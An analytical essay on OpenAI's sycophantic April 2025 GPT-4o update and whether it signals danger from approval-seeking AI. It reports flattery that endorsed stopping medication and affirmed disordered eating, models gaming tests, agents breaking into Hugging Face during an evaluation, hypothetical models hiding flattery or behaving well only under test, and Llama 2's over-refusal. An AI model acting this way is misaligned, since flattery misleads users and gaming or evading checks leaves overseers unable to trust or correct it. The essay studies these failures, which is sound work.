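HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a vibe check. In this check, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well look for problems that the automated tests and the A/B test might miss. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures and released HH.

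OpenAI had given a milder account in its post of 2 May. It wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's report of a Slack channel about sycophancy. The two could both be literally true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of the formal results, or if they described the gushing praise as a problem of tone, which it also was. But OpenAI's account suggests that the company overruled a vague unease, while the newspaper's suggests that it overruled the objection of a team that had correctly identified the fault. Neither account establishes whether the people who approved the release had seen the channel.

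The accounts also differ on what outweighed the testers' concerns. OpenAI credited "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and did not mention that people had returned more often, although it listed "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measured. The accounts may also differ on the order of events. The Times places the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI said only that its experts try each model before launch, and described the A/B test last. If the Times has the order right, Model Behavior was objecting to a version that had already outperformed the other versions, which is harder than raising a doubt early.

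Staff who objected have some reason to remember their objection as sharper than it was, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe it as vague. The Slack channel is probably the most reliable detail, since three people described it and it would have left a written record. In both accounts, the company's own specialists were uneasy, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers from users.

It is still unclear who decided to release the update. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including who authorised the release, what scores an update needed and what scores this one received. The Times later reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but did not say who made the final decision.

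OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers' vibe checks on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

### Why the A/B test could not catch flattery

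OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred when they saw them side by side, and by how much people used each version. The first of these was also one of the reward signals in the update's training. To see why that matters, suppose that a rating depends on just two things:

rating = how much the answer helped + how much the user enjoyed the flattery

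Training on ratings pushes the total rating up, and the A/B test then checks whether it went up. The total will rise whether the model became more helpful, more flattering, or both. It can rise even if the model became less helpful, as long as the added flattery raises ratings more than the lost helpfulness lowers them.

An A/B test can still expose some failures of this kind of training. If a reward model has misjudged what users like, real users' responses can reveal the error, as they did with version 12 of Meta's chat characters. But if users like flattery, it will look like an improvement in a test of what they like.

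There is good experimental evidence that users like sycophantic answers, at least at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People given the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. An A/B test would have counted the first two effects as successes and not measured the other two.

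Asking users whether the model was fair would not have helped much either, because participants called the approving version and the other version objective about equally often.

The gap in ratings probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because the flattering model was compared with one instructed to find the user's behaviour morally unacceptable, which most people dislike being told. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that included a neutral AI. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to go on talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

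In another experiment, Naveed and Fain found that extra flattery did little to raise users' satisfaction. They had 200 people discuss questions such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version that put accuracy first and 4.41 for the ordinary version. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic did no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

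This makes HH's win harder to interpret. HH was presumably tested against the version then in general use, which staff called GG and OpenAI restored after the rollback. By Altman's account, GG already flattered users too much. If more flattery added little to HH's appeal, part of its lead may have come from real improvements in coding, science or memory. The A/B test could not separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of flattery.

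### How an average hides a rare harm

Even if people disliked flattery, an average rating would be a poor way to find serious but uncommon harm. Here is an invented example. Suppose users rate conversations from 1 to 10, and the old model averages 7. A new model is slightly more pleasant, which adds 0.2 to the rating in 999 conversations out of 1,000. In the remaining one, it encourages someone to stop taking a medicine they need, and that person's rating falls from 7 to 1. The change in the average is

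0.999 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 6 ≈ +0.19

The new model still has a comfortably higher average rating. For the one bad conversation to cancel out the gain, its rating would have to fall by about 200 points on a ten-point scale. The rating may not fall at all, because a person who wanted to hear that stopping was a fine idea might give the conversation a 9, which would raise the average.

Even a rare fault can affect many people at ChatGPT's size. If each of its 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a fault in one conversation in 1,000 would affect 500,000 of them every week. Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of A/B testing, which he expected to go wrong wherever the typical and average outcomes differ. In this example, the average effect on people's lives could easily get worse even though the typical conversation gets a little better.

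OpenAI could have found such cases by reading conversations instead of averaging their ratings. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It had received a hint in March, when Altman and other leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some colleagues to look into it.

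The company also had some reason to distrust usage as a measure of quality. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this does not show that heavy use hurt them. Either way, a rise in usage is weak evidence that users are better off.

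### The test that OpenAI lacked

Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and some experts told the Times they were astounded that OpenAI was not using one. Georgetown Law notes that Anthropic's questions are publicly available, along with a second set of sycophancy tests.

In Anthropic's test, a user states an opinion and then asks the model a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that opinion. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would match it about half the time. When Naveed and Fain ran three sets of these questions, on philosophy, politics and research into language technology, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's view between 72% and 80% of the time.

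OpenAI also knew about the risk. It said staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's views and mood back at them. None of that research had become part of the release process. The Times reports that work on a sycophancy test had already begun.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that OpenAI did not know the model went against the company's own goals because OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests". But he doubted that the missing tests were the full explanation, and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

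Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the answer depends on the test. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with a version under instructions to be strongly sycophantic:

| What the test measured | Ordinary version | Strongly sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the user's view on language-technology research | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault | 24.6% | 62.7% |
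| Had the right answer after repeated challenges | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Gave warmer feedback on work when the user said they liked it | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The first three tests separate the versions clearly. The fourth, which is closest to what people complained about in April 2025, does not separate them at all because the ordinary version already gave warmer feedback nearly every time. OpenAI could have had the same difficulty if it had tested HH only against GG, since a new model can look normal beside one that already flatters. A fixed limit on flattery would avoid this, but someone would have to set it in advance. These results come from a newer, smaller model with different system prompts, so they can only suggest how HH would have scored.

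Adler and Mowshowitz both wanted OpenAI to have a test for every goal in the Model Spec. Those tests would have covered sycophancy, which the document already prohibited. Mowshowitz saw a more basic problem, which was that OpenAI tested for particular faults and not for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted the company to hold a large brainstorming session on what might go wrong next and write tests for the problems it identified. He thought OpenAI had disclosed enough about its decision to release the model to show that its process was close to a five-alarm fire.

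The hands-on testers mattered because they could notice faults that nobody had thought to test for. Mowshowitz would have given them a veto. If they collectively felt that something was off, OpenAI would have to persuade them before launching, and at the very least find out what was bothering them. OpenAI later adopted part of this idea by promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

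OpenAI has never disclosed how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened regularly, giving testers a veto would have stopped many good updates, and overruling them in April would have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. Mowshowitz's smaller demand is easier to defend. Model Behavior had already described what it disliked about HH, and spending a few days reading HH's replies with that complaint in mind would have taken OpenAI very little effort.

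## The case that it was a warning about approval-seeking AI

Some people think the April update exposed a problem with training AI on human approval, and that the problem will get worse as models become more capable. None of them set out the whole case in one place, but their statements fit together as an argument:

1. Developers train chat models to write answers that people approve of.
2. People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.
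3. Where approval conflicted with OpenAI's written rules, GPT-4o followed approval.
4. OpenAI did not recognise this before the release.
5. A more capable model with the same training would do the same thing less visibly.

### Cotra's sycophants

The fear of approval-seeking AI is older than ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references to check and no trusted adviser. Some applicants are Saints, who want the child's life to go well. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The rest are Schemers, who want the money and power for their own purposes.

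The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but would choose whichever plan sounded best to an eight-year-old. Hiring the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own would put an eight-year-old's judgment in charge of the company. A trial period wouldn't help much either, because the child would pick whoever made things seem to go best. Sycophants and Schemers can do well on all these tests.

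The child stands for people training a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, in which developers mostly judge a model by its outward behaviour. Cotra's Sycophant models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". Her examples are much worse than anything GPT-4o wrote. A financial adviser model that earns approval when customers seem to get richer might steer them into Ponzi schemes. A biotechnology model that earns approval for quick cures might secretly release a pathogen it already understands. Cotra also thought such models might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to check on them.

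She was describing what could happen with far more powerful systems, and she noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. GPT-4o's flattery therefore can't confirm her whole account, but it is a real example of the mechanism she starts from, in which evaluators sometimes reward bad behaviour because it looks good.

Cotra also asked what happens after people discover the bad behaviour and start giving it low scores. Models might learn to correct people's mistakes, or they might "just learn to cover their tracks better", and developers might be unable to tell which had happened. The rollback did not test this, because OpenAI restored an older version instead of penalising HH's flattery.

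### How well April fits the argument

Emmett Shear made the strongest objection to using people's ratings as a reward, predicting that OpenAI's way of training on user feedback would "inevitably lead to further issues like this one". VentureBeat reported that he expected the same trouble from other large providers, including Microsoft with Copilot.

His contrast between maths problems and people explains why approval might be an especially bad thing to optimise. If a model finds a trick that fools a maths test, someone can later check the working and spot the error, but when a trick fools users, the people who would have to notice it are the ones it fooled. His "inevitably" is still too strong, since Meta's team trained on users' heart reactions at a low weight and saw no blatant gaming.

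The conflict with OpenAI's written rules worried Steven Adler. After his remark to Goldman about the model's different goals, he went further in his own article, describing the model as "disobeying OpenAI's goals" by deceiving users with false flattery. That wording could suggest that GPT-4o knew the rule and chose to break it. OpenAI's account suggests instead that the company's own mix of rewards trained the model away from the rule.

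This is not very reassuring, since obedience to the Model Spec was itself part of the reward. Adler blamed developers' general methods for making models helpful and controllable, and said nobody could yet fully solve the problem because it is "extremely hard to align a model to the precise values you want". Zvi Mowshowitz took the weakening of OpenAI's primary reward signal to show that a new signal can upset a balance that an earlier fix depended on, so developers can't assume a solved problem will stay solved.

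OpenAI had no formal test for flattery, and it overrode some testers who felt uneasy about the update. It is therefore not quite accurate to say that the company did not notice the problem, as Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* did when it expressed dismay that the update had gone out "without anyone realizing the problems". That newsletter briefing relied on the company's first explanation.

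In its list of lessons, OpenAI wrote that its tests would never catch everything, and that with subtle matters such as tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". In April, two days of user complaints were enough to make the company act, but that was because the flattery was absurd. Transformer noticed that many users seemed to like it, so the public alarm depended on the people who found it ridiculous or frightening. A model that adjusted its praise to each user would have given those people much less to complain about.

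### Whether a better model would hide it

Harlan Stewart thought people had caught GPT-4o only because it flattered so badly, and he expected AI to flatter more skilfully "someday soon". If he is right, it was lucky that the April 2025 replies were so embarrassing, because a subtler model could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

Esben Kran, who founded the AI safety group Apart Research, told VentureBeat that now OpenAI had admitted its mistake, "the exact same thing may be implemented, but instead without the public noticing". He was worried about what a company might choose to build, although people often quote him alongside Stewart as if the two agreed. The two dangers need different safeguards, because tests by outsiders would help against a company that wants its product to flatter people discreetly, but much less against a model that can recognise a test.

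Kran and his colleagues had built such an outside test, DarkBench, which measures six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, including sycophancy. They ran it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google, and GPT-4o had the lowest rate of sycophancy. They presumably tested a version from before the April update, so the result mainly shows that a good score on one version is weak evidence about the next. DarkBench may also have missed some of the flattery, because Sam Altman thought GPT-4o had been too sycophantic for at least a couple of updates.

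Georgetown Law cites research in which sycophancy increased with model size. It also cites a warning that future models may give wrong answers that look right on questions too hard for people to check. But the research measured how often models agreed with users, so it doesn't show that sycophancy is harder to detect in larger models.

Mowshowitz gave another reason to expect trouble from more capable models. He was discussing cheating in general, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that sometimes wrote code just to pass a programming test without solving the problem. As a model improves, he argued, it finds more ways to cheat in its training tasks, and it becomes harder for developers to close them all off. Suppose training includes n tasks, and the model has a chance q of finding a rewarded cheat in each one. The chance that it finds at least one is

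1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 tasks and a q of 0.1%, the chance of at least one rewarded cheat is 63%. If a more capable model raises q to 0.5%, the chance is over 99%. These percentages overstate the danger, because one rewarded cheat among 1,000 tasks probably teaches a model very little. But the average number of rewarded cheats also rises, from one to five, and it keeps rising with the model's ability unless the developers' checks improve as quickly.

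A more capable model could be better at working out what users would want if they thought about it, and developers can use capable models as checkers. Cotra reports that optimists hope to reward one Sycophant for exposing another. Pessimists reply that most powerful models will be Schemers, which don't care about approval and would do better by cooperating with each other. That reply does little to support the argument here, because if the danger is a model that wants approval, offering it approval for reporting flattery ought to work, at least where people can verify the reports.

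Greater capability would therefore lead to the predicted hidden flattery only if models got better at pleasing people faster than developers got better at checking them. In April 2025 OpenAI checked its models very badly, and by its own account could have done much better.

### Who called it a warning shot

Relatively few of the people cited for this argument used the phrase "warning shot". Cotra wrote years before the update. Adler, Shear and Stewart described a danger in their best-known comments on the update but didn't use the phrase. The phrases "early warning" and "canary in the coal mine" in VentureBeat's article on Kran came from the reporter, not Kran.

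John Pressman described OpenAI's trouble with flattery and Anthropic's with cheating as warning shots. He wrote that people were not taking them as seriously as they might deserve, partly because outsiders "do not know what is happening" inside the companies. In his view, either the companies were already taking every reasonable precaution, which he considered the bad news, or "they could be idiots".

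Pressman's distinction affects how much anyone can learn from the episode. If a company trained a model on approval and ended up with HH, that would be strong evidence that the method is dangerous if the company had been careful, but much weaker evidence if an ordinary precaution might have prevented it. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had been very careless, and counted this as good news because there were obvious mistakes to fix. He also called the recent failures "additional warning shots", which could improve people's predictions and serve as calls to action. But the more he blamed OpenAI's process, the less he could learn from the April update about what happens when developers do everything right.

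In the Guardian article *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT*, Stokel-Walker (2025) called the sycophancy "a warning shot about the issues around AI that are still to come". He was warning about a different danger, that people would come to trust and depend on chatbots that companies design to keep them engaged. This could happen even if the models had no aims of their own.

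In July 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a post by a writer called Fiora, listed GPT-4o as the first of three OpenAI warning shots. The second was o3, a model whose written reasoning contained strange phrases and references to "the watchers". The third came that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In Fiora's view, OpenAI had caused all three by increasing training pressure until it got the surface behaviour it wanted, with no interest in what the model was learning underneath.

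Fiora wrote the post in an afternoon and later added a note telling readers to discount everything after the list and its explanation, because a prediction that Anthropic's Claude was better had failed. The explanation for o3 is especially doubtful. One commenter on the post agreed that the sycophancy and the Hugging Face attack were "extremely serious" warning shots but thought o3 didn't belong with them. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had publicly warned against training a model's written reasoning to look acceptable, and that there was little evidence OpenAI had trained o3 that way.

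The Hugging Face attack has the closest connection to approval-seeking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A model that goes this far to learn how it will be graded is much closer to Cotra's Sycophant than one that calls a bad business idea genius. But the agents were seeking a score on a technical test, and they were far more capable than GPT-4o and trained differently. Their behaviour makes it more plausible that training can produce a model that seeks a high score, but it can't show that GPT-4o was such a model.

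OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). In its long post about the April 2025 update, OpenAI described mistakes in the launch and never used that phrase.

Several commenters on Fiora's post welcomed warning shots. One wrote, only partly as a joke, that more of them before AI is capable of taking over "would be extremely useful". Another preferred to discover a training failure from a model that clumsily gamed its reward than to learn of it years later from a superintelligence. A third claimed, without giving measurements, that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had been more sycophantic than any released version of GPT-4o, but that few people cared because few used it. If that is true, the alarm in April 2025 had as much to do with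 ChatGPT's popularity as with how badly the model behaved.

### From flattering to aiming at approval

The argument is weakest where it moves from a model that flatters people to one that aims at their approval. The summary of *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a podcast interview, describes Cotra's Sycophants as seeking praise even by taking "actions they know we wouldn't want them to". Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's replies in April depended on such knowledge. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user", and Adler spoke of the model's goals, but both were describing how it behaved, which a habit of flattery would also explain.

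Cotra gives an example of why training leaves this question open. Suppose people show a neural network many red objects that all have the same shape, and tell it that they are "thneebs". The network could learn to recognise either the colour or the shape and get a perfect score. Researchers have found that networks usually go by colour, though most people would assume that shape mattered. To find out which the network learned, someone has to show it a red object of a different shape or a thneeb-shaped object in another colour.

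User ratings have the same ambiguity. If most people who leave ratings enjoy praise, a model that praises everyone will score about as well as one that works out what each person wants to hear. The informative cases are people who dislike praise and say so, because the two models would treat them differently. GPT-4o ignoring a user's custom instructions is weak evidence that it praised people out of habit.

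There is also reason to expect a model to learn a simple habit first. In Cotra's example, a network that has learned to recognise red already gets every answer right, so training does little to teach it about shape. Praising everyone is similarly easy to learn, and while it keeps getting high ratings, training does little to replace it with something more sophisticated.

But this holds only while flattery wins approval. Once users tire of hearing that they are geniuses, or a developer starts to penalise obvious flattery, training will favour anything else that still wins approval. That could be honest, useful answers, or it could be keeping track of who is judging the model and what they will accept. Trying to train away the habit of flattery could therefore push a model towards the aim of winning approval. Adler worries that a model might learn to avoid only obvious flattery, which would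 be an early stage of this.

The generalised drive that Mowshowitz feared would be a more direct route, because rewarding flattery would itself produce the aim. He offered this as a possibility, without experimental evidence from GPT-4o, though researchers have since tested the general idea on other models. He suspected that developers who discover they have rewarded cheating have to go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned to cheat, however expensive that is. OpenAI's rollback only partly matched this advice, because the older version had also learned to flatter people.

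The optimists in Cotra's article doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals. They find her three characters too human, and expect models to act mostly out of habit or to have goals limited to a particular task. GPT-4o fits that description fairly well. But optimists also tend to think training will most easily find a model that follows the spirit of what its developers wanted. The April update is evidence against that, since OpenAI wanted honest help and got a model that told people to be proud of coming off their medication.

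### Why a habit could be dangerous anyway

The argument doesn't depend on GPT-4o having aimed at anything. Stick insects came to look like sticks over many generations because birds ate the ones they could see, not because the insects tried to deceive them. Training can similarly make behaviours that earn approval more common and those that people catch and punish less common. Flattery that people don't recognise earns approval, so training can make it more common whether or not anything in the model intends to hide it.

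An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can respond to a bad idea frankly, with obvious flattery, or with subtle flattery that leaves out the worst objection. Users' approval scores for these replies average 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. Before training, the model uses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. As in the earlier business plan example, training multiplies each starting chance by exp(score/β), with β = 0.1, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

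The developer then adds a checker that catches 90% of the obvious flattery and 10% of the subtle kind, and takes 1 off the score each time. The average scores are now 0.5 for frankness, −0.1 for obvious flattery and 0.6 for subtle flattery. If the developer goes back to the original model and trains it again with these scores, the result is very different:

| Reply (all numbers invented) | Before training | Trained on approval alone | Trained with the penalty |
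|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 80% | 19% | 85% |
| Obvious flattery | 15% | 72% | Under 0.1% |
| Subtle flattery | 5% | 9% | 15% |

The penalty helps a lot, because the model is now frank most of the time. But subtle flattery has become more common than it was under training on approval alone, and three times as common as it was at the start. The developer would also be misled if they used the same checker to measure success, because it would flag about 1.5% of the replies when nearly 15% contained flattery.

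In this example subtle flattery beats frankness whenever

extra approval > chance of being caught × penalty

Here the extra approval is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 0.1, so training favors subtle flattery. Raising the penalty to 3 would reverse that and cut subtle flattery to about 2% of replies. But if the checker caught only 1% of subtle flattery, the penalty would have to be more than 20 to outweigh the extra approval. At that level, a few false alarms over deserved praise could train the model never to praise anything.

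The example assumes that subtle flattery wins more approval than frankness, which may not be true for every user or subject. It also assumes that the developer keeps using users' approval as a reward. In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should help when people come to regret advice they enjoyed. But if they never discover that the advice was bad, they may still be satisfied months later, and training will still reinforce it.

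Developers can still find the problem if the flattery is a habit, because after training the model will keep flattering subtly even when someone tests it with a better checker. A model that aimed at approval could recognise the new test and be frank until it was over.

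## The case that it was an ordinary training and testing error

Nathan Lambert, who had reconstructed how OpenAI probably used its thumbs ratings, called the April update "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He wrote on 4 May 2025 that a surprising number of respected people he knew in AI instead believed OpenAI had made the change on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction.

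Most of the support for his view comes from how the episode went. Users noticed the fault almost at once, and OpenAI removed it within days by restoring an older version. The company identified a likely contributing cause, a reward based on user ratings, which researchers already associated with flattery. Nothing in the screenshots suggested that the model was planning or hiding anything. If the episode was only a training and testing error, it mainly shows how carefully companies should release models, and it shows little about what goals more capable models will have.

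### How a competent team could release it

Lambert didn't think the mistake required unusual carelessness. Developers often end up with a model that seems odd in ways they can't pin down, and they may start to doubt their own judgment. His example was Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than the previous version because it hallucinated and behaved strangely, though he thought its faults were minor.

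Lambert estimated that OpenAI looked at hundreds of signals before a release. Nearly all of them were positive for this update, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it. AI researchers spend their careers trying to raise test scores, so they tend to trust numbers over hunches. Considering how little the labs know about their own models, Lambert found it "impressive that things like this don't happen more often".

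He did blame OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests, and for training directly on user data without enough controls. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, he added that reinforcement learning gives developers less detailed control than training a model to imitate example answers. Developers can delete a stock phrase they dislike, such as "as a language model", from the example answers, but reinforcement learning supplies only scores, so there is no text to edit.

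*OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) quotes Andrew Mayne, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, on how sensitive models can be to small changes. A colleague had wanted to replace "polite" with "helpful" in an example prompt. Mayne showed him that a model focused only on being helpful became so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns, and the prompt kept "polite". "These models are weird," Mayne concluded. Editing a prompt is quite different from adding a reward signal, but people who have seen a one-word change have this effect are less likely to look for a motive when a whole update goes wrong.

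### An outage report for a personality

OpenAI's post of 2 May has the form of a postmortem, the report engineers usually write when an online service fails. It explains what broke, why the company's checks missed it and what the company will change. Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to "a good outage postmortem" in which the incident was "an AI personality bug". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly blamed "lapses in quality control during the alignment process", but did not treat the result as harmless. It described a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger, and got "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

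The comparison with an outage is limited because engineers can often confirm what caused one, but OpenAI never reported retraining the model without the suspected cause. Georgetown Law says no single feature turns sycophancy on or off. It cites the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought a full solution would need "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained".

OpenAI could also reverse the update easily because it ran ChatGPT on servers it controlled and had kept the old version, though anything people had already done on the model's advice was harder to undo.

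OpenAI's post is structured like an engineering report, but the company did not call the fault an ordinary bug. It concluded that it should treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, "like we do other safety risks". A simple mistake could have caused the fault in the April update, and such mistakes could still be a safety problem.

### A familiar failure of measurement

Lambert's later lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* used the April update to introduce over-optimisation and distinguished it from the more familiar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what the developers wanted. Lambert therefore called over-optimisation "a measurement/metric problem".

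His main evidence is an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. To study this effect without constantly asking people for ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgment and called it the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on its preferences. They then trained a chat model to score highly on one of the smaller models, and scored its responses with both that model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

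An invented curve with the same shape shows why this is hard to notice. Let d be how far training has moved the chat model from its starting point. Suppose the score that the developers see is 4d and the real quality is 4d − d²:

| Distance from the start (d) | Score the developers see | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

The developers should stop at 2, but they can't tell that from the score they are watching. If they could measure the real quality, they would know when to stop. They can also penalise the model for moving too far, or use a better reward model. In the experiment, quality started to decline later and fell more gradually with larger reward models.

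An earlier case also supports the view that the sycophancy was an ordinary engineering error. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, saying that harming any "process or life form" would be unethical. People blamed RLHF for making models absurdly cautious. Lambert attributes such refusals mostly to an overly cautious period of development and says the complaint faded very fast. Researchers now have tests that measure over-refusal directly.

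The April update fits this account less well than the refusals do. Lambert's lecture describes the true goal as "actual user satisfaction", but users in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH, so by that measure it hadn't passed the peak. Judging HH to be worse requires a different standard, such as whether people's lives go better after they take its advice, and no developer has a gold reward model for that. Franzen compared sycophantic AI to fast food, which can leave people worse off even if they enjoy it every time.

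A sycophancy test can catch the kinds of flattery its designers thought of, so the lack of one is a fair explanation for much of what went wrong in April. But a developer who tries to measure whether what people approve of is good for them soon runs into Ajeya Cotra's worry that those people may not know. Lambert, whose lecture discusses the episode under the heading "Over-optimization enables misalignment", doesn't deny the connection, and he sees the same process today in models that exploit the software grading their work.

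### What quick detection shows

OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of finishing the rollout. That was fast, but OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. HH had already been through an A/B test and a vibe check, and according to Altman, at least one earlier update had also been too flattering.

The people who complained may not have been typical users. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thought OpenAI had perhaps "gone a bit too far", but pointed out that developers on Twitter do not represent most of OpenAI's users.

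Harlan Stewart's point that GPT-4o was simply bad at flattery is the main objection to taking comfort from this. A company's record of faults contains only the ones it found, so its detection looks better than it is. In an invented example, a company's models develop 50 crude faults and 50 subtle ones, and users catch 49 of the crude faults within days but only 5 of the subtle ones. The company now knows of 54 faults, over 90% of which are crude ones that users caught quickly. It could easily conclude that its users catch nearly everything, when 46 faults remain in its products, 45 of them subtle.

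Subtle flattery might do less harm per conversation, but it can last longer. If a subtle fault did a tenth as much damage each day as the April update but went unnoticed for a year instead of four days, it would do about nine times as much damage in total (0.1 × 365 ÷ 4 ≈ 9).

The quick discovery still gives some support to the view that this was an ordinary error. Public complaints can be an effective last check on faults that people find absurd, and a model that told strangers their terrible ideas were genius was plainly not hiding anything. This is good evidence that this particular model was not scheming, but we can infer little from it about what the same training would do to a model that could tell which users would object.

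### Whether people overreacted

OpenAI withdrew the update in four days, so the fault might not justify many new procedures. Each extra test or approval delays the next update, and most updates presumably improve the product. Even this one had "some very good parts", Altman wrote in the post where he called the personality annoying. Lambert wondered whether the new ChatGPT might have been "a far better assistant" in most conversations and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate.

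OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a new check delayed each one by a week, users would wait a total of 35 days for improvements to avoid four days of a bad model. By this rough calculation, the check would be worthwhile only if a day of the bad model did about nine times as much harm as a day of an average improvement did good. The bad model clearly could do that much harm to someone deciding whether to stop antipsychotic medication, but probably not to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

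This is a reasonable argument against slow approvals for every change. It is a much weaker argument against the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, because Anthropic had already published suitable questions, and a company can run a fixed set of questions on a model without delaying a release by a week.

Some people rejected the connection with AI safety altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted lumpenspace, a pseudonymous commentator who thought it obvious that a related fault, the tendency of OpenAI's o3 model to make up sources, "has nothing to do with alignment". The remark wasn't about GPT-4o. Applied to the April update, it would be wrong in the broad sense of alignment, because the model didn't behave as its developers intended. It could still be true that neither fault involved a model with aims of its own.

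Lambert complained to ChinaTalk that members of the safety movement had used up their political capital by raising the alarm in 2023, after which "nothing bad happened for 18 months" and people moved on. He thought the public would have been much more receptive to a call to slow down if they had stayed calm until the sycophancy episode. He evidently considered the episode serious enough to support such a call, even though he blamed a simple error.

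### What the developers intended

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she confirmed that the sycophancy was unintentional. She said attempts to make a model more useful could lead to excessive praise, especially if the team gave too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. She acknowledged this as a mistake.

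Her best-known remark, "We didn't bake in enough nuance," has been reported in two different contexts. In VentureBeat's report of the session, she was discussing earlier attempts to reduce hallucinations, which had led models to hedge compulsively. But Franzen wrote on 2 May, also for VentureBeat, that she meant the way OpenAI used feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Georgetown Law followed the second version in July. The first is probably closer to what she said, because the detail about hedging is specific and unlikely to be a reporter's invention. If so, people have been explaining the flattery with a remark about models being too reluctant to commit themselves, an older and nearly opposite fault. This matters little to the case for an ordinary error, because she separately admitted that the team had overweighted users' feedback.

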